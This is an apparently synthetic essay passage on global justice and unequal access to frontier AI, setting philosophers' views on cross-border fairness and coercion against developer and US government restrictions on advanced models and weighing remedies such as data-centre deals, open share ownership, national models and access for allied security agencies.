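The United States has most of the leading developers but ranks only 21st in AI use, so living in a developer's home country doesn't seem to matter much for ordinary use. The gap in use between the Global North and South widened to 12.6 points. Microsoft attributes the gap largely to poor access to electricity and the internet and to a lack of digital skills. Country bans can explain little of it because developers serve most poor countries, and lifting the bans would not help people without electricity.

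The figures count anyone who used a tool at all, which hides large differences in how much people use it. Anthropic publishes an index that divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. In June Australia scored 6.40, Brazil 0.96 and Haiti 0.14, according to El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude*. Australia used Claude about 46 times as much per working-age person as Haiti.

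Microsoft's estimates of generative AI use are weakest for the countries that American companies exclude. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that the data are sparse for Russia, Iran and parts of China. Microsoft hasn't yet counted some newer services, and ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* reports that the next edition will probably raise China's figure.

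Most of the inequality between countries would therefore remain even if no company excluded anyone by nationality. A foreigner's complaint against a developer is strongest when it concerns the newest models and abilities such as those of Mythos, which even a country with good electricity and skilled engineers may be unable to get.

### Does justice stop at the border?

Philosophers disagree about whether people in different countries owe one another fair shares or only help in serious need. Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, takes the narrower view. He argues that a state forces its citizens to obey its laws, but also makes those laws in their name and expects them to uphold the system as partly their own. Citizens can therefore demand a justification for the inequalities the system produces. Foreigners can't, because the laws weren't made in their name. On this view, everyone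 has duties to relieve extreme suffering and respect basic rights, but only fellow citizens owe one another fair shares of income and opportunity.

Nagel applies this to immigration. A state enforces its entry rules against foreigners but doesn't ask them to accept those rules as their own, so it need only show that the rules don't violate their basic rights. If he is right, the American government could give American hospitals first use of a model that speeds up paperwork without owing Kenyan hospitals an explanation. It would have more trouble defending a refusal of access that left Kenyan patients exposed to a lethal attack.

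Nagel argues that rulers can't escape the demands of justice by never claiming to act in anyone's name, because even colonial rulers expect their subjects to uphold the law and claim that it serves their interests. This is awkward for Anthropic, whose stated purpose as a public benefit corporation is to develop AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. A company that says it restricts Mythos for everyone's sake, and expects everyone to respect the restriction, is doing something like what Nagel thinks creates a duty to justify. An ordinary exporter that claims only to be making money would owe foreigners less.

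Michael Blake (2001), in *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He thinks people everywhere are entitled to the conditions for running their own lives, such as enough food and freedom from violence. Coercion normally interferes with people running their own lives, so a state that taxes people and enforces property law against them has to justify the system to each of them, including those who end up with least. It therefore has to consider how its citizens' shares compare. It doesn't coerce foreigners in this way, so they are entitled to enough but not to equality with its citizens.

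In *Globalization and Global Justice*, Nicole Hassoun (2012) accepts the link between coercion and justification but points out that much coercion is international. Trade rules, sanctions and patent agreements limit what people may do in countries that had little part in writing them. In her view, a coercive institution is legitimate only if its subjects can get what they need to decide for themselves whether to accept its rules. Nobody can do that without food and water, and most people also need some education and health care.

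Hassoun's conclusion holds more parties responsible than Blake's does, but it also requires only that people have enough. On this view, if international rules on trade and exports leave Kenyan hospitals unable to operate safely, the institutions behind those rules have to help. It doesn't follow that Kenyans are entitled to the same chatbot as Americans. An argument for equal access across borders needs a stronger premise, such as the view that Rawls's difference principle should apply to the whole world, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* attributes to his early critics.

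Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel take a position between equal shares and emergency help. In *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, they answer Nagel by denying that people must share a state before they can demand more than humanitarian aid. They think an international body that makes rules that matter to people should take those people's interests into account and give them reasons. This is close to what Buchanan and Keohane require of global institutions, and it suits a frontier developer better than either extreme. Anthropic could publish why it excludes a country and answer objections from people who live there, without having to supply everyone equally.

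According to the Cairo Review, the political philosopher Aaron James argues that trade should bring fair gains to everyone who takes part, and that strict patent rules can be fair between rich countries but unfair to poor ones, which lose the chance to catch up. The Cairo Review applies this argument to limits on AI, which may disadvantage developing countries even when the limits are aimed at China. The argument works better for governments, which write the rules of trade, than for one company among several. A Kenyan startup that Anthropic turned down could still buy from OpenAI, but it couldn't escape an American rule that applied to both companies.

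### Should foreigners have a say?

In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) argues that a state has no right to close its borders unilaterally. He holds that a democratic state must justify its use of coercion to everyone it coerces, through procedures in which they can take part. Border guards coerce foreigners by using force against some and threatening many more, so foreigners must have a part in deciding the rules. On his view, a state's borders need not be open, but its citizens can't settle the question alone.

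David Miller (2010) replies in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* that Abizadeh has confused coercion with prevention. A mugger who demands a woman's purse at gunpoint makes her do one particular thing, while a doorman who keeps her out of a club stops her from doing one thing and leaves her free to do others. Miller thinks people need an adequate range of options to run their own lives, not every option. In his view, a state that keeps someone out should have reasons for doing so, but it doesn't have to give them a vote.

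Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, answers Miller partly by pointing out that most criminal laws also forbid one act and leave people free to do countless others. If that were enough to make a law preventive rather than coercive, a state could forbid its own citizens many things without owing them a vote. Miller's distinction does seem to prove too much here, but it may still explain why a single refusal is less serious than a legal system that governs someone's whole life.

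*Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* makes a related argument against Abizadeh, that states owe democratic legitimation only to people whom they coerce involuntarily and indefinitely. A citizen is subject to her state's laws for as long as she lives there, but border guards usually take no further action against a foreigner who gives up on crossing.

Abizadeh's argument doesn't seem to require Anthropic to justify its ownership rule to the Singaporean shipping firm, because Anthropic doesn't use or threaten force when it closes the firm's account. The firm might face force if it regained access under a false name and a court ordered it to pay damages. But courts enforce contracts in general. If that were enough to give outsiders a say, a French baker who refused to ship cakes to Brazil would have to consult Brazilians. Abizadeh could reply that states must justify their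 contract and property law as a whole to foreigners, but not each use a company makes of it.

The June 2026 order was coercive, but the Commerce Department threatened only Anthropic. A Kenyan hospital that lost access to Fable received no letter and was not ordered to do anything. On Abizadeh's principle, the government therefore owed Anthropic a democratic justification for the order but may not have owed the hospital one, although the hospital had even less say in the decision. Including the hospital would require a principle that everyone seriously affected by a decision should have a say in it. That principle is much broader, and could also give Kenyans a say in American interest rates, which affect them too.

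Laura Valentini's *Coercion and (Global) Justice* (2011) offers a way round the difficulty by counting a system of rules as coercive if it foreseeably and avoidably restricts people's freedom, whether or not anyone threatens them. American export law restricts what the hospital can buy, so it would count. But her test, like Nozick's proviso, depends on what the restriction is compared with, and a company that declines to sell something it invented hasn't obviously made anyone less free than before.

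Miller's argument applies easily to the shipping firm. The firm can translate its documents with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is nearly as good as Fable 5.2 on a general index, so it has an adequate range of options. The argument worked much less well in April for a foreign hospital that Anthropic hadn't chosen, because no rival sold anything like Mythos. The hospital had other ways to protect its computers, such as installing updates, but these may not have given it an adequate range of options. If they didn't, Miller would have to treat the refusal as a real limit on the hospital's ability to run its own affairs, and ask for a stronger justification.

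### A company without citizens

Most of these arguments explain why a state may care more about its own people. A company has no people of its own in this sense. Someone in Ohio and someone in Nairobi may both pay Anthropic $20 a month, and neither helped to write its rules. If special duties come from sharing a state, Anthropic as a company has no such duties to the Ohioan, so it can't appeal to them to justify putting her first.

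Suppose a developer can safely serve only 100 hospitals. Cyberattacks close each hospital at home for an average of two days a year, and each hospital abroad for ten because its software is older. The developer's model would halve the closures in both places.

| | Days of care saved per hospital each year | Days saved by giving all 100 places to this group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Hospitals at home** | 1 | 100 |
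| **Hospitals abroad** | 5 | 500 |

To put the home hospitals first, a government would have to value a day of care for a citizen more than five times as much as a day of care for a foreigner. Some voters might accept that, but Nagel's view gives it little support because emergency care is close to a basic right. A company would need some other reason to choose the home hospitals, such as that they were better at keeping the model safe or that a fix to their software would also protect hospitals abroad.

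A company's managers are citizens and may want to help their own country. But this makes the decision look more like an exercise of power on America's behalf, which again raises the question of who authorised them. Anthropic adopted the ownership rule without being legally required to, and wrote in its September statement that responsible AI companies should make sure the technology serves "US and allied strategic interests".

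Anthropic's reasons for the rule also differ in whom they could persuade. A Singaporean employee of the shipping firm could accept that a foreign army shouldn't get Claude through her employer, even if she thought the risk small, but she has no reason to accept that American companies deserve protection from competitors. A Chinese official could use Anthropic's main argument against Claude. The June order showed that the American government can compel an American company within hours, so a Chinese hospital would have similar grounds for distrusting Claude. One could reply that the American government is far more accountable than the Chinese one, but the argument would then depend on a judgement about the two governments as well as on what their laws allow.

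When a state orders a company to exclude foreigners, the company can fairly say that it obeyed the law, and the state has to justify the rule. This defence doesn't cover refusals that go further than the law requires. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have let the American government approve customers for their most advanced systems. Foreign applicants to these developers depend on both the government, which may legitimately favour its citizens, and the company, which may legitimately choose its customers. Neither has to tell a rejected applicant which of them refused.

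### Selling India a supercomputer

Governments have argued about this kind of exclusion before. According to the Cairo Review, by 1987 the Reagan administration had been debating for years whether to let India buy an American supercomputer. The Pentagon objected because India had a nuclear weapons programme and close ties to the Soviet Union. The Commerce Department eventually granted a licence for a mid-powered machine, the Cray XMP-14. Two years later the Bush administration faced the same question about Brazil and Israel.

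The decision resembles Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos, since in both cases the buyer got a less powerful version of what the seller could supply. But India could negotiate, because it had diplomats and knew which government was deciding. A Kenyan hospital that wanted Mythos in April had no one to negotiate with except a company that hadn't asked for applications. State control therefore has one advantage over company control for foreigners, because states have long-established ways of dealing with one another.

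The XMP-14 was also a physical machine, so once it was in Delhi, a later administration could refuse spare parts but couldn't easily stop it from running. Woodward and Rogoyski see the June order as a shift from controlling things to controlling relationships, because it cut off a service running on computers that the customers didn't own. British users lost the service along with everyone else, and at the same moment so did companies that reached the models through large cloud platforms. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

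Countries that fear losing such a service often build their own. The United States degraded the civilian satellite navigation signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe, Russia and China all built or rebuilt their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars, even though most of Europe was allied with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises of access to AI are even harder to trust, because the companies making those promises have obligations to their shareholders, creditors and home government.

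### A share or a say

Some proposed remedies would give excluded countries more of the benefits of AI, and others would give them more influence over decisions.

Leicht suggests that countries offer cheap electricity to American companies that build data centres there, in return for a contractual guarantee of access to the strongest models. A company that broke its promise would lose the power supply. If the American government wanted to cut off the country, it would face angry American companies with money at risk. The sums could be large, since Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion.

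The guarantee depends on the foreign government's threat to switch off the power, which works only if officials consider it before they issue an order. The June order gave Anthropic about 90 minutes, and under a similar order a company would obey its own government and accept the loss of power. The other side also makes demands in these bargains. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the United Arab Emirates, which is planning a five-gigawatt campus with American partners, accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. Countries where few people use AI are often short of electricity, so they have the least to offer.

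Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in the companies that develop AI as capable as humans across most tasks. Even strategic rivals could invest, perhaps up to a limit such as 20% for any one country. Shares could carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, everyone may buy shares with one vote each, only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI may buy shares with ten votes, and founders and other key parties could receive shares with 1,000 votes.

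Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to compare open investment with an American government project. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If 4.2% of the world's people, roughly the American share, owned the whole project equally, the coefficient would be 1 minus 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that global share ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, so open investment would be slightly less unequal. He thinks taxes on the profits would widen this advantage, because governments around the world would spend the money on their citizens.

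The comparison works better for money than for control, because the owner of one founder's share would have as many votes as 1,000 ordinary shareholders. It is also about to become less hypothetical. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was about to list its shares at a value of more than a trillion dollars, and that observers expected OpenAI to follow in the new year. If 30 million Kenyans each invested $10, they would together own 0.03% of a trillion-dollar company. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but he thinks that charities or governments could buy shares for them and that most realistic alternatives would give them even less influence.

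Owning shares in an AI developer wouldn't give anyone access to its systems. A Chinese pension fund could hold stock in Anthropic while its staff were barred from using Claude. The fund could vote for directors, but they would be under pressure to raise profits and would still have to obey American export law.

A country could instead build its own models, which would give it the clearest say over how they work. Woodward and Rogoyski think no country except the United States and China is on a credible path to doing this at the frontier. Training costs are rising, and on current trends a single large model will cost more than a billion dollars to train by 2027. Britain's public supercomputer in Bristol uses about 5 megawatts, while a cluster for training a frontier model uses 25 to 35 times as much.

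Countries can afford smaller national AI projects. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open model to a national language costs less than $10 million, and that the computers needed to run open models for government and critical services cost tens of millions to a few hundred million. They advise countries to store the weights themselves, since a foreign government can shut off a hosted service. Open models handle much routine cyber defence, such as sorting security alerts and deciding which patches to install first. They are less effective against attackers who use the newest models. About 70% of the national projects in one index also involve a foreign partner, usually American.

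The fourth remedy is narrower and could start soonest. Woodward and Rogoyski want developers to keep supplying allied countries' cybersecurity agencies, critical infrastructure and emergency response teams even when they restrict access for everyone else. Anthropic moved in this direction in June, when NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly received access to Mythos. An agency with access could scan its country's hospitals without giving each of them an account.

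| Remedy | What share of the benefits does it give? | What say does it give? | Who gains least? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Data centres for guaranteed access** | The strongest models, while the guarantee holds | Bargaining power over the country's own access | Countries short of electricity |
| **Shares open to the world** | Profits, without access | Votes in proportion to wealth, and fewer for some | People with no savings |
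| **National models** | A weaker model that nobody can switch off | Control over that model only | Countries without engineers or computers |
| **Access for allied agencies** | Protection against attacks | Little, since the developer or its government picks the agencies | Countries that aren't allies |

The last remedy depends on who counts as an ally. Kenya might qualify, since the United States named it a major non-NATO ally in 2024, but Tanzania has no such status. A hospital in Dar es Salaam may run the same software as one in Nairobi and face the same criminals. The criminals aren't acting for the Tanzanian government, so Tanzania's diplomatic status isn't evidence of whether the hospital would keep the model safe. The developer could judge that by examining the hospital's controls, as it would for a hospital in Ohio.
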